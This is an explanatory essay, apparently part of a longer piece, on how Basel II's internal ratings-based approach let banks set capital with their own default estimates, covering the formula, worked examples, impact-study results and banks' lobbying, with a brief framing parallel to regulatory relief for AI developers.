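# Capital relief as the incentive for Basel II internal ratings, and the parallel with regulatory relief for AI developers

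## How did Basel II let a bank's own ratings set its capital?

Basel II is the usual name for the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against their risks. The Committee consists of bank supervisors from the Group of Ten industrial countries and a few others, who agree on minimum standards and then propose them for adoption in their own countries. The main novelty of Basel II was the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, under which a bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and a formula written by regulators turns those estimates into the bank's minimum required capital. Lower estimates give a lower requirement. Regulators wanted banks to adopt this approach, and meant it to require somewhat less capital than the simpler alternative. A similar bargain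 has since come up in AI policy, under which developers of the most capable models would face lighter regulation if they adopted an approved safety framework, a written policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards each result requires.

### Bank capital and its cost

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest is capital, chiefly shareholders' equity, which is what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Some long-term debts that rank behind depositors also count as capital, up to a limit. The bank lends out its capital too, but when loans go bad, those who provided the capital bear the loss before depositors do. Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans, funded by €8 million of equity and €92 million of debt. A €5 million loss would reduce the equity to €3 million, and depositors would lose nothing. A €10 million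 loss would wipe out the equity, and someone else would have to cover the remaining €2 million.

When a bank's losses exceed its capital, the state often bears the rest. Insured depositors have little reason to ask how safe their bank is, and one bank's failure can bring down others. Regulators therefore don't leave the amount of capital to the bank, but set minimum required capital, the least they let it operate with.

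Banks treat this requirement as a cost. Shareholders take losses first, so they expect a higher return than lenders do. If shareholders want 12% a year and lenders 4%, each extra million euros of required equity costs the bank €80,000 a year. Most tax systems also let a bank deduct the interest it pays on debt but not the dividends it pays on equity. Deposit insurance keeps deposits cheap even at a risky bank, and lenders may charge a very large bank less because they expect a government rescue (an implicit guarantee). The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise capital, since holding less of it frees resources for profitable investment.

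Economists dispute how much of this cost is real. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, in *Fallacies, irrelevant facts, and myths in the discussion of capital regulation*, point out that the return on equity includes a premium for risk. That premium must fall as a bank holds more equity, because each share then carries less risk, so the 12% in the example would fall too. They also distinguish the cost to the bank from the cost to society, since the extra tax a bank pays when it has less debt goes to the government. Pfleiderer (2011), who co-wrote the paper, told the US Senate that policies that favour debt perversely distort how banks fund themselves, and likened them to giving a uranium processing plant a tax break for locating in a populated area. But tax breaks and guarantees are worth money to a bank whether or not they are good policy, and a bank that believes equity is expensive will still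 try to need less of it.

### Basel I and the flat 8%

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, introduced a calculation that all later Basel agreements kept. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect the asset's risk, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must be at least 8% of that total. Basel I had only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Loans to the governments of rich countries generally carried 0%, home mortgages 50% and loans to companies 100%. A €100 million corporate loan therefore required €8 million of capital, whether the borrower was financially sound or close to bankruptcy.

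The average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major banks in the Group of Ten then rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the Committee by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999). They could not separate the effect of the rule from that of pressure by investors. The review also describes how banks learned to get round the rule. Because equity seems more expensive than debt, Jackson and colleagues write, banks naturally see capital standards as a form of "regulatory taxation" and look for ways to avoid it.

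The oldest way was to change the mix of borrowers. A bank could lend less to companies with a BBB credit rating and more to riskier BB companies, which pay higher interest, without changing its required capital.

Securitisation reduced a bank's capital requirement by more. A bank would sell €100 million of good loans to a separate company that it sponsored, which paid for them by selling bonds to investors. To make the bonds attractive, the bank promised to absorb the first losses, say up to €4 million. Good loans seldom lose more than 4%, so the bank kept nearly all the risk. But the rules required it to hold capital only against the promise, equal to the full amount promised, so its requirement fell from €8 million to €4 million. If the sponsored company made the loans itself, so that the bank never owned them, the rules treated the same promise as an ordinary guarantee and required capital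 of 8% of it, or €320,000.

Banks could also lower their capital requirements by lending for shorter terms. A loan to a bank outside the group of rich countries carried a risk weight of 100% at thirteen months but 20% at eleven. Among countries with equal credit ratings, Jackson and colleagues found that lending to those outside the group was more concentrated at short terms.

By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of securities outstanding from such programmes, excluding mortgages, equal on average to over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitise for other reasons, such as cheaper or more varied funding, so the figure is only a rough gauge of avoidance. Jackson and colleagues still concluded that capital ratios were starting to lose their meaning for some banks. The flat charge worked against the purpose of a capital rule by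 making it worthwhile for banks to move their safest loans off the books and keep the riskiest.

### Three pillars and three methods

The obvious fix was to make the risk weights follow risk more closely. For most corporate loans, the bank that made the loan has the best information about its risk, and many companies have no public credit rating. Some large banks had also spent the previous decade building models of their own credit risk. Basel II used that work but did not let a bank's model produce the capital figure directly.

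The agreement has three parts, which the Committee called pillars. The first sets minimum capital for credit risk, market risk and operational risk (the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems). Under the second, supervisory review, banks assess how much capital they need, and supervisors check the assessment and can demand more than the minimum. The third requires banks to publish information about their risks so that investors can judge them.

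For credit risk, the first pillar offered three methods. In the standardised approach regulators fix the risk weights, partly by reference to outside credit ratings. Corporate loans weigh 20% if the borrower's rating is AA- or better, 50% in the A range, 100% from BBB+ down to BB- and 150% below that. An unrated company normally gets 100%, exactly as under Basel I. The IRB approach comes in a foundation version and an advanced version, which differ in how many numbers the bank supplies:

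| Input for a corporate loan | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD): the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year | No PD; an outside rating picks the weight | Bank | Bank |
| Loss given default (LGD): the share of the loan lost if it does | No LGD | Regulators: 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan | Bank |
| Exposure at default (EAD): the amount owed at that point | Regulators' rules | Regulators' rules | Bank |
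| Maturity | No general adjustment | Usually fixed at 2.5 years | The loan's own term |
| Risk weight | Regulators' table | Regulators' formula | Regulators' formula |

A bank needed its supervisor's approval before using its own ratings to set its capital. It also needed to have used a broadly suitable rating system for at least three years and to have at least five years of data behind its estimates of probability of default (PD), although supervisors could relax these two conditions during the first years. The bank sorted its borrowers into internal grades and assigned an average PD to each grade. This required judgement both in choosing a borrower's grade and in estimating how often companies in that grade default. For corporate loans, the PD could not be below 0.03%.

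### The formula

For a loan to a large company that has not defaulted, the Basel Committee's 2004 text gives these equations, with PD and LGD written as decimals and M as the maturity in years:

```
w   = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R   = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w)

b   = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K   = [ LGD × N( G(PD)/√(1 − R) + √(R/(1 − R)) × G(0.999) ) − PD × LGD ]
      × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

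Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD
```

K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan. The bank reports how often such borrowers default in an average year. The formula converts that into how often they would default in a terrible year, calculates the loss, and subtracts the part the bank should already have covered.

The N(…) term converts PD into the probability of default in a terrible year. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. The model behind the formula treats a company as defaulting when its assets are worth less than it owes, so G(PD) marks how far the assets must fall. It also assumes that a single common factor, which can be thought of as the state of the economy, pulls all borrowers up or down together. G(0.999) sets that factor at a level so bad that the bank should see worse only once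 in a thousand years. According to the Committee's 2005 note, this strict standard was also meant to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates. It gave every bank the same margin for error, however careful its ratings were.

R, the asset correlation, measures how closely a borrower's fortunes follow the common factor. It ranges from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest, and w determines where in that range a company falls. The Committee reasoned, with supporting data from its members, that a weak company is more likely to fail because of its own problems, while a strong one tends to fail only when the whole economy is in difficulty.

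Subtracting PD × LGD removes the expected loss, the amount a bank should lose on such loans in an average year. Banks are supposed to cover that loss through interest and provisions, leaving capital to absorb unexpected losses. The last factor adjusts for maturity, because a longer loan gives the borrower more time to deteriorate. It equals 1 for a one-year loan and rises with maturity, and b makes the rise steeper for safe borrowers because their credit quality has more room to decline. Finally, multiplying by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, converts K into risk-weighted assets, so that applying the standard 8% charge gives K again.

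The Committee chose this model partly because each loan's capital charge depends only on that loan. This made the rule workable for many kinds of bank, but it meant the rule ignored how well a particular bank spreads its risks. It also affects incentives, because a bank can calculate how much changing one estimate would change the capital required for each loan.

### One loan, two estimates

Take a loan of €100 million with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, and run it through the formula twice.

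| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation, R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, at an LGD of 45% | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Less expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement, K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Capital on €100 million | €7.4 million | €5.6 million |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

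The calculation agrees with the illustrative weights at the back of the 2004 text, which are 92.32% and 69.61%. A later reprint of the annex, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), has the same figures. Risk-weight functions of this family are still in use. SAMA's *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based Approach to Credit Risk* (2022), part of the Saudi central bank's rulebook, tabulates weights on the same assumption of 2.5 years.

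Halving the PD cuts capital by only about a quarter, because the default rate in a terrible year falls more slowly than the average rate, and the correlation and maturity factor both rise. The proportional effect is larger for very safe borrowers. Halving the PD from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the risk weight by a third, from 29.65% to 19.65%. Across the printed range, the same €100 million needs between about €1.2 million of capital, at the minimum PD of 0.03%, and about €19 million, at a PD of 20%, compared with €8 million at every PD under Basel I.

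Capital is exactly proportional to LGD, because LGD multiplies both terms inside the square brackets. With a PD of 1%, lowering the LGD from 45% to 30% lowers the requirement by a third, from €7.4 million to €4.9 million. Home mortgages have their own formula, but their printed weights are also proportional to LGD. At a PD of 1%, the weight is 56.40% with an LGD of 45% and 31.33% with an LGD of 25%.

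Loss given default (LGD) is the input with the strongest proportional effect on capital. For corporate loans, only banks on the advanced version can estimate it themselves, since the foundation version fixes it. The LGD has to reflect a recession, when lenders recover less. The Committee considered writing a function to convert average LGDs into recession LGDs, as the formula does for probabilities of default, but judged that banks' methods were still changing too much for a single function. It instead asked banks to estimate recession LGDs themselves under supervisory standards, which left them a good deal of room.

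### Two rewards

A bank could gain from this system by adopting the IRB approach and, separately, by reporting a low PD. Suppose the borrower in the example is an unrated company whose true PD is 1%. The standardised approach requires €8 million of capital. If the bank moves to the IRB approach and reports the PD honestly, it needs €7.4 million, so it saves €0.6 million just by changing method. If it then reports a PD of 0.5%, it saves another €1.8 million, and this second saving grows as the reported PD falls. At the funding costs assumed earlier, the €1.8 million is worth about €145,000 a year on a single loan.

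In principle a regulator can offer the first reward without the second. It could take, say, a flat 5% off the required capital of any bank that runs an approved rating system, whatever the ratings turn out to be. Basel II did not work like that. The Basel Committee said in 2004 that it wanted to keep the overall level of required capital broadly unchanged "while also providing incentives to adopt the more advanced risk-sensitive approaches", and it provided those incentives through the level of the formula itself. (How large they were meant to be, and how large they looked once banks did the sums, is a separate matter.)

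As a result, the benefit of adopting the IRB approach depended on whom a bank lent to. In the rating-agency records that the Committee used as a benchmark, about 1% of BBB companies defaulted within three years, or roughly a third of a percent a year. The IRB risk weight at that default rate is between 49% and 63%, compared with 100% under the standardised approach. For BB companies, the three-year figure was 7.5%, or around 2.5% a year, which gives an IRB weight of about 122%, compared with the same 100% standardised weight. Adopting IRB would therefore tend to lower the capital requirement of a bank with mostly sound borrowers, even if its estimates were scrupulous, and raise that of a bank lending mainly to weak companies.

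Raising all IRB credit requirements by the same proportion reduces the reward for adoption but not the reward for a low estimate. The Committee kept the option of doing this with a single scaling factor, which it provisionally put at 1.06. In the example, that factor raises the requirement for a bank that reports honestly from €7.4 million to €7.8 million, which removes most of the reward for adoption. The requirement at a PD of 0.5% also rises, to €5.9 million, so reporting the lower figure still saves a quarter of the capital, and the saving rises slightly, to €1.9 million. Capital floors, which limit how far a bank's requirement may fall below the amount a simpler rule would give, do reduce the reward for a low estimate, but only for a bank that has reached the floor.

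Basel II was supposed to let a bank save capital by lending to a safe company instead of a risky one, which Basel I had not done. Regulators could not have removed the reward for a low estimate altogether without giving up that goal. But the formula uses the PD the bank reports, so the bank saves the same €1.8 million whether it finds a safer borrower or gives the old one a better grade.

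## How large a saving did regulators intend, and how large a saving did the studies project?

In statements in 2001 and 2002, the Basel Committee called the saving meant to draw banks to the IRB approach a "modest" or "tangible" incentive, but gave no percentage. The percentages came from quantitative impact studies (QIS), surveys in which banks calculated how much capital a proposed rule would require. The Committee used the early studies to adjust the formula until it was satisfied with the result. The later studies, run after the 2004 agreement, projected a fall in required capital large enough to worry US regulators.

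### Two aims and no percentage

The Basel Committee's *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), a press release from June of that year, restated the Committee's aims that the average bank on the standardised approach should need as much capital as before, and that banks should have a capital incentive to move from that approach to the IRB approach. The Committee had given its reasons five months earlier in *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), which listed "incentive compatibility" as an objective, meaning that the capital rules should encourage banks to keep improving how they measure and manage risk. The Committee hoped that banks would move from the standardised approach to the foundation version of IRB, and then to the advanced version, as their systems allowed.

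Regulators described the same ladder to the banks. In *The new Basel capital proposal*, a speech to international bankers, US Federal Reserve governor Meyer (2001) said that the risk weight on a given asset should fall as a bank moved to more sophisticated methods. Meyer explained that part of the saving would come from replacing the conservative values that regulators set for the foundation version, such as the loss given default (LGD). A bank that found these values too strict could gather its own evidence, convince its supervisor and move to the advanced version.

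The one number that the January 2001 proposals gave for the saving was a limit. According to the Bank of England's *Bank capital standards* (2001), a bank's credit risk requirement under the advanced version could not, for the first two years, fall below 90% of what the foundation version would give for the same loans. Moving from the foundation version to the advanced version could therefore save at most 10% during that period. The limit did not apply to the saving from moving from the standardised approach to the foundation version.

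The Basel Committee wrote in its *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (2002) that it did not intend any material rise or fall in the minimum capital of the banking system as a whole, but also that it recognised the need for "tangible incentives" to adopt the advanced methods. These two statements are compatible only if the saving is small or other banks have to hold more capital. Suppose that banks with 80% of all required capital move to the IRB approach and save 5%, while the other banks' requirements stay the same. The total falls by 4%, which a regulator might call immaterial, but a 15% saving would reduce it by 12%.

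### Adjusting the formula

The formula the Basel Committee proposed in January 2001 would have penalised many banks for adopting the IRB approach. The second impact study, QIS 2, began in April 2001 and drew 138 banks from 25 countries, although only 55 could give complete figures for the foundation version and only 22 for the advanced one. *Results of the Second Quantitative Impact Study* (2001) reported that the credit risk requirement of large banks in the Group of Ten (G10) countries would rise by 6% under the standardised approach and by 14% under the foundation version, but fall by 5% under the advanced version. The Committee described the higher charge for the foundation version as "counter to the Committee's desired incentives". Most of the increase came from corporate loans, and many banks blamed the formula for raising capital too steeply as borrowers became riskier.

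In *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals* (November 2001), the Basel Committee stated its objective as a "modest capital incentive relative to current capital requirements" and asked banks to test a lower and flatter formula developed by its working groups. For an unsecured corporate loan of €100 million with a probability of default (PD) of 1%, the January formula had required €10 million of capital, compared with €8 million under both Basel I and the new formula. The change was much larger for weak borrowers. At a PD of 10%, the requirement fell from €38.6 million to €21 million, while at the minimum PD of 0.03% it rose slightly, from €1.1 million to €1.4 million.

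Regulators therefore designed the formula to produce a saving, and reworked it when it did not. In June the Committee had compared the IRB approach with the new standardised approach, but in November it compared the foundation version with banks' existing requirements under Basel I. The saving is the same against both benchmarks only if the standardised approach leaves a bank's requirement unchanged. It was meant to do so for the average bank, but the two benchmarks can differ widely for an individual bank.

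QIS 3 tested a complete set of proposals from October 2002, and more than 350 banks from over 40 countries took part. The Basel Committee (2003) was satisfied that the framework now produced requirements "broadly consistent with the Committee's objectives". Required capital would have fallen by 6% among the US participants.

Until the last round of consultation, in 2003, the charge for corporate loans covered both expected and unexpected losses. The Committee's final text removed expected losses and changed how banks could count provisions against bad loans. Both changes affected the overall level of capital, and the Committee introduced the 1.06 scaling factor mainly to offset the decrease. It set the size of the factor using the QIS 3 results, adjusted for the changes.

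The example loan from the previous section, with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, shows roughly how this worked. If expected loss is included, the formula requires about €8.0 million of capital on a loan of €100 million. Removing expected loss lowers the requirement to €7.4 million, and multiplying by 1.06 raises it to €7.8 million. The factor was thus a correction to the total level of capital. It was based on what banks had reported in 2002, when the economy was weaker than during the next two studies.

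### QIS 4 in the United States

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) ran their own US study of the 2004 text and reported the results in *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (QIS 4). The study began on 29 October 2004 with 26 institutions, 15 of which had also taken part in QIS 3. Each institution calculated its capital requirement under the advanced version of IRB and the advanced method for operational risk, and the agencies compared the result with the existing US rules, which followed Basel I. They left out the standardised approach and the foundation version because they did not propose to offer either in the United States. QIS 4 therefore measured how far requirements would fall under the new rules, but not how much a bank would save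 by choosing one Basel II method over another.

The institutions worked on a "best-efforts" basis. They had no final US rules, they did not have to meet the standards a bank would need for approval, and supervisors did not check their figures. The agencies did add a detailed questionnaire about how each institution had produced its numbers, and they considered the data better than those of QIS 3.

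Required capital for the 26 institutions together fell by 15.5%, and the median fall was 26%. Those figures cover only the capital a bank would need on top of the reserves it may count against expected losses. With the reserves included, the aggregate fall was 12.5%. Requirements for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity, fell further, by 22% in aggregate and 31% at the median. Banks consider equity their most expensive funding, so the Tier 1 figures may be the better guide to what the change was worth to them.

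The falls were very uneven across types of lending. The agencies broke down the 12.5% figure, because they could not assign reserves to particular kinds of loan:

| Type of lending or risk | Change in required capital, all institutions together | Contribution to the total change, in percentage points | Change at the median institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity lines of credit | −74.3% | −4.6 | −78.6% |
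| Other home mortgages | −61.4% | −6.8 | −72.7% |
| Loans to large companies, banks and governments | −21.9% | −7.4 | −29.7% |
| Credit cards | +66.0% | +4.0 | +62.8% |
| Operational risk | New charge | +9.2 | n/a |
| Total, including other items | −12.5% | −12.5 | −23.8% |

Mortgages, including home equity lines that let homeowners borrow against their house as needed, made up 17% of required capital under the old rules but account for more than 11 percentage points of the reduction. The average risk weight on an ordinary home mortgage was under 22% in QIS 4, even with expected losses included, compared with 50% under the old rules. The banks estimated an average LGD of only about 18% on these mortgages, and required capital is proportional to LGD.

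Required capital for credit cards rose because the banks expected about 4.5% of balances to default within a year and expected to lose more than 90% of the money in those defaults. The new charge for operational risk also offset part of the fall elsewhere. Without it, required capital would have dropped by more than a fifth.

The median fall is much larger than the aggregate fall mainly because the aggregate weights each bank by the capital it needs, while the median counts every bank equally. For example, suppose one bank needs $80 billion of capital and two others need $10 billion each. If the requirement falls by 10% for the big bank and by 30% for the other two, the total drops from $100 billion to $86 billion. That is an aggregate fall of 14%, but the median fall is 30%.

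Size accounts for only part of the gap in QIS 4. When the agencies gave more weight to institutions with more exposures, the median reduction was 21.7%, still well above the aggregate reduction of 15.5%. The rest of the gap probably comes from a few institutions whose requirement rose or hardly fell, since such cases affect an average much more than a median. These were most likely banks with large credit card businesses. The aggregate is the right figure for judging how much capital the banking system would lose, but a typical participant would have seen a reduction closer to the median.

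QIS 4 left out the 1.06 scaling factor, so it showed a larger fall in required capital than the 2004 agreement would have produced. As a rough correction, adding 6% to the whole requirement would reduce the aggregate fall from 15.5% to about 10%, and the median fall from 26% to about 22%. Both are still well above the 6% fall that US banks reported in QIS 3. Besides the rule changes and the better economy, the agencies noted another difference between the studies, which was that the institutions new to QIS 4 had historically lower loan losses than the average QIS 3 participant.

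### The same loans at different banks

A bank may have a low capital requirement simply because its borrowers are safe. To find out whether this explained the differences between banks, the agencies asked some of them for their risk estimates on a set of shared national credits. These are large loans split among several banks, each of which rates the same borrower. The banks' capital requirements for identical loans still varied significantly, and certain banks tended to have consistently lower requirements than the rest.

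The agencies also asked several institutions to estimate the risk of mortgages with specified features, such as a borrower with a credit score of 720 and a loan worth 80% of the value of the house. The resulting capital requirements again differed materially. The agencies concluded that the differences came more from the banks' data and methods than from who they lent to.

Consistently low estimates come from a bank's method, because random errors would have made its estimates low on some loans and high on others. The agencies found many possible causes. Some banks had estimated LGD for a recession and others had not. Banks also used different discount rates to value the money they recovered from defaulted borrowers, and drew on different historical periods. The rules allowed several of these choices, so stricter compliance would not have removed them.

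The range of LGDs shows how much this could matter. For home equity lines, a quarter of the institutions reported an average LGD of 17.4% or less, and another quarter reported 51.1% or more. With the same PD, a bank with an LGD of 51.1% would need almost three times as much capital as one with an LGD of 17.4%. Some of that gap surely reflected real differences between loans, and some of the estimates were very rough.

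In 2004 no US bank's capital requirement depended on the PD or LGD it reported, so these results do not show that banks were shading their estimates to save capital. A bank that wanted a lenient formula had some reason to report high figures, since a large projected fall in capital might lead regulators to tighten the rules. The test shows that banks could disagree persistently about the same loan before a low estimate could reduce their capital requirements. Later disagreements of the same kind therefore do not alone prove that the capital incentive influenced banks' estimates.

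### QIS 5 and its warning

The last study before Basel II took effect covered 31 countries. Banks outside the United States did their calculations in late 2005, and the Committee added limited data from the 26 institutions in QIS 4. The Committee classed banks as large if they had more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, a diversified business and international operations, and put all smaller or more specialised banks in a second group. This time the IRB results included the 1.06 factor.

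The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) gives these average changes in required capital compared with Basel I. The number of banks behind a figure is in brackets where the Committee supplied it for that group:

| Bank group | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB | Method each bank was most likely to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, G10 | +1.7% (30) | −1.3% (43) | −7.1% (62) | −6.8% (82) |
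| Smaller or specialised, G10 | −1.3% (130) | −12.3% (108) | −26.7% (12) | −11.3% (146) |
| Large, Europe | −0.9% | −3.2% | −8.3% | −7.7% |
| Smaller or specialised, Europe | −3.0% | −16.6% | −26.6% | −15.4% |
| Large, other countries | +1.8% (3) | −16.2% (6) | −29.0% (4) | −20.7% (6) |
| Smaller or specialised, other countries | +38.2% (50) | +11.4% (5) | −1.0% (2) | +19.5% (54) |

The European rows overlap with the G10 rows because they include the European members of the G10. The last two rows are weak evidence about the rest of the world, because they cover only eight countries and a few banks with unusual businesses sway the averages.

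The 6.8% reduction in the last column is the best single estimate of Basel II's effect on required capital at large G10 banks. It is much smaller than the 15.5% reduction in QIS 4, but it came after the Committee had added a factor meant to prevent a reduction. Home mortgages contributed most to it, as they had in the United States. They also help to explain why the reductions were larger at smaller G10 banks, which did more of their lending to households.

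The Committee warned against comparing the table's columns with one another. Many banks supplied figures for only one or two methods, so each column describes a different set of banks. A bank that lends mainly against houses will see a large fall in required capital under any of the methods. If such banks are common in the advanced column, its average reflects their loans as much as the method.

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist who argues that large banks shaped Basel II to their own advantage, contrasts a fall of 26.7% under the advanced version with a rise of 1.7% under the standardised approach. Both figures are in the table, but the first is the average for 12 smaller or specialised banks and the second is the average for 30 large ones. None of the large G10 banks in the study expected to use the standardised approach in practice. The comparison shows a large saving for smaller banks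 and an increase for large ones, which is the opposite of the pattern expected if the rules favoured large banks. It also doesn't measure how much a bank would gain by changing method, because no bank is in both averages.

### Comparing like with like

To measure that reward, the Committee separately compared each pair of methods using only banks with figures for both. For large G10 banks, the foundation version required 13.3% less capital than the standardised approach, and the advanced version required 5.1% less than the foundation version. For smaller G10 banks, the corresponding reductions were 8.1% and 6.6%. The European results were similar to those for large G10 banks, with reductions of 12% to 14% and just under 7%.

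A large bank that needed €100 million of capital under the standardised approach would need about €87 million under the foundation version and about €82 million under the advanced one. This calculation assumes that both steps apply to the same bank, which is only roughly true because not every bank in the first comparison was also in the second.

In the main table, large G10 banks' capital requirements rise by 1.7% under the standardised approach and fall by 1.3% under the foundation version, so the reward for adopting internal ratings appears to be only about 3%. The like-for-like figure is more than four times as large. Ignoring the Committee's warning can therefore understate the reward as easily as overstate it. Lall's contrast of 28 points is too wide, but the corrected figures still support the conclusion that large banks stood to gain from internal ratings.

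The foundation version required less capital than the standardised approach at 65% of the G10 banks that calculated both, so about a third had no capital incentive to adopt it. This is to be expected from a formula that requires more capital for loans to weak borrowers. The advanced version required less capital than the foundation version at 79% of the banks with the relevant figures.

These numbers also have weaknesses. Only 39 of the 82 large G10 banks supplied figures for more than one method. According to the Basel Committee, banks typically took less care over the simpler method that they did not intend to use, which is the baseline here. The calculation also ignores the temporary floors that would limit how far a bank's requirement could fall in the first years. Even so, 13% for the first step and 5% for the second are the closest figures we have to an official measurement of the reward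 for adoption. The second is well within the 10% that the Committee had been ready to allow in January 2001. Readers may disagree about whether 13% is "modest", but it amounts to €1.3 billion on a requirement of €10 billion.

### How far to trust the projections

Most criticisms of QIS 4 concern its timing. In 2004 the US economy was growing and few borrowers were defaulting. The PD for each grade is a long-run average, which should steady the results, but banks also move borrowers between grades as their finances change. The agencies gave the example of a company that a bank puts in grade 5 in good times and in grade 7, which has a higher PD, in a downturn. Analysis by the agencies and some participating institutions suggested that the capital requirement for certain kinds of lending could vary by 20% or more between the best and worst points of a recent US business cycle.

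An increase of that size could in principle have reversed the aggregate result, since raising required capital by a fifth from 84.5% of its old level brings it to 101%. But the agencies' 20% figure applied to particular portfolios, and total required capital would rise that much only if most of them deteriorated together. At the median institution, the same increase would still leave the requirement about 12% below the old one. A rule that requires as much capital as Basel I at the bottom of a recession and less the rest of the time also lowers average required capital over the whole cycle.

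Poor data made the projected fall in required capital too large in several ways. Only a handful of institutions had adjusted their LGDs for a recession, and even fewer had counted the costs of pursuing a defaulted borrower, although the rules required both. Many had less than the required five to seven years of data, and even longer records often did not cover a downturn. Other shortcomings made the projected fall too small. Most institutions' systems could not identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have lowered their capital charge, and a few institutions that lacked data had deliberately chosen cautious estimates.

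The US agencies could not quantify any of these errors, and concluded that it was unclear whether QIS 4 had overstated or understated the capital that a fully working Basel II would require. That finding is sometimes a reason to set the study aside, but it also means the true fall might have been larger than 15.5%. The agencies were firm about the direction of one effect, stating that the good economy had lowered the capital figures.

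The effect of the missing supervisory review is harder to judge. In a working system, supervisors would have rejected estimates that ignored recessions, which might have raised many of the lowest figures. Banks also had no money at stake in the estimates they submitted in 2004, as they would in a working system. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how banks' estimates would turn out under both supervision and a financial incentive.

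QIS 4 also left out any extra capital that supervisors might demand under the second pillar, and the US leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital as a share of total assets, unadjusted for risk. These omissions matter a great deal for predicting how much capital banks would hold, but they don't affect how far the formula itself would lower the requirement, which is what the study was meant to measure.

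QIS 5 shared many of these problems. The Committee reported better data than in QIS 3 but said that banks still had work to do on recession LGDs, and economic conditions were again good in most of the countries. The business cycle also affects the like-for-like comparison between methods. Under the standardised approach, an unrated company has a risk weight of 100% regardless of economic conditions, and in QIS 2 about 70% of corporate exposures at G10 banks had no outside rating. In a recession, an IRB requirement would rise while much of the standardised requirement stayed the same, so the capital saving from adopting IRB would shrink when banks had the least capital to spare.

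US regulators and the Committee drew different conclusions from this evidence. The US agencies acknowledged that results like those of QIS 4 would be a concern if a working system produced them, and in September 2005 they announced a slower timetable with additional safeguards. The Committee met in Berlin on 24 May 2006 to decide whether its formula needed to change, and it did not raise the scaling factor. Cancelling the 6.8% fall at large G10 banks would have required raising the factor from 1.06 to at least 1.14, and probably higher, because the factor applied only to credit risk.

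The Basel Committee (2006) kept the scaling factor at 1.06. It accepted that the good economy had influenced the results, but said that it could not measure by how much, and that the remaining uncertainties in the data did not justify an adjustment "at this stage". Its chairman, Jaime Caruana, said that the Committee expected supervisors to make sure banks kept a solid capital base throughout the economic cycle. The Committee also advised banks to be cautious about letting the new minimum influence how much capital they held.

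## Did large banks back internal ratings because of the capital saving?

In 1998 many large banks asked to set their capital with their own credit models. The Basel Committee offered the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach as a compromise, and the banks criticised its details for years. They began to support it at about the time that a large capital saving became likely. Daniel Tarullo, a law professor at Georgetown University who was writing a book on Basel II, concluded that the saving had persuaded them. The banks gave other reasons in public and never cited the saving as one.

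### From full models to internal ratings

The main lobby for large banks was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of major US and European banks. Lall (2011), in *From failure to failure*, dates the IIF's campaign to November 1997, ten months before the Basel Committee announced it would revise Basel I. The IIF wanted regulators to give more recognition to banks' own systems for measuring risk, including credit risk models, and argued that these systems tracked risk more closely than Basel I's fixed risk weights.

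A full credit model goes further than the IRB approach. The bank estimates the range of possible losses across all its loans, taking into account how much its borrowers tend to default at the same time, and bases its capital requirement on that range. A bank with loans spread over many countries and industries could expect its own model to give a lower requirement because of that spread, which the regulators' formula leaves out. For that bank, the 1998 request probably meant holding less capital as well as measuring risk better.

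Regulators had doubts about using internal ratings. Lall writes that at the Committee's September 1998 conference, Bank of England economists described "significant hurdles" to using them, and two Federal Reserve economists found that rating systems at large American banks were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first proposal, in June 1999, relied mainly on outside credit ratings and contained only a few paragraphs on internal ones. American Banker's *Risk-Indexed Capital Rules Proposed by Global Panel* called the proposal less radical than some industry leaders had advocated. By then the IIF had set up a committee to influence the revision, and American Banker's *New Group Seeks Clout in Basel Rulemaking* listed executives from Citigroup, Bank of America and Chase Manhattan among its members.

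In February 2000 the IIF published a report defending internal credit models as robust and as a good way of "maximizing shareholder value". The IIF's chairman, Sir John Bond, called on the Committee to recognise internal ratings so that banks could become more competitive by holding capital in line with their actual risks. Matching capital to risk makes a bank more competitive chiefly by lowering the capital it holds against safer loans, so Bond's argument already relied on some capital saving. According to Lall, every member of the Committee had accepted internal ratings by the middle of 2000. When the Committee published its detailed version in January 2001, the IIF welcomed the advanced approach as one of seven areas in which the Committee had taken its advice.

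### Tarullo's inference

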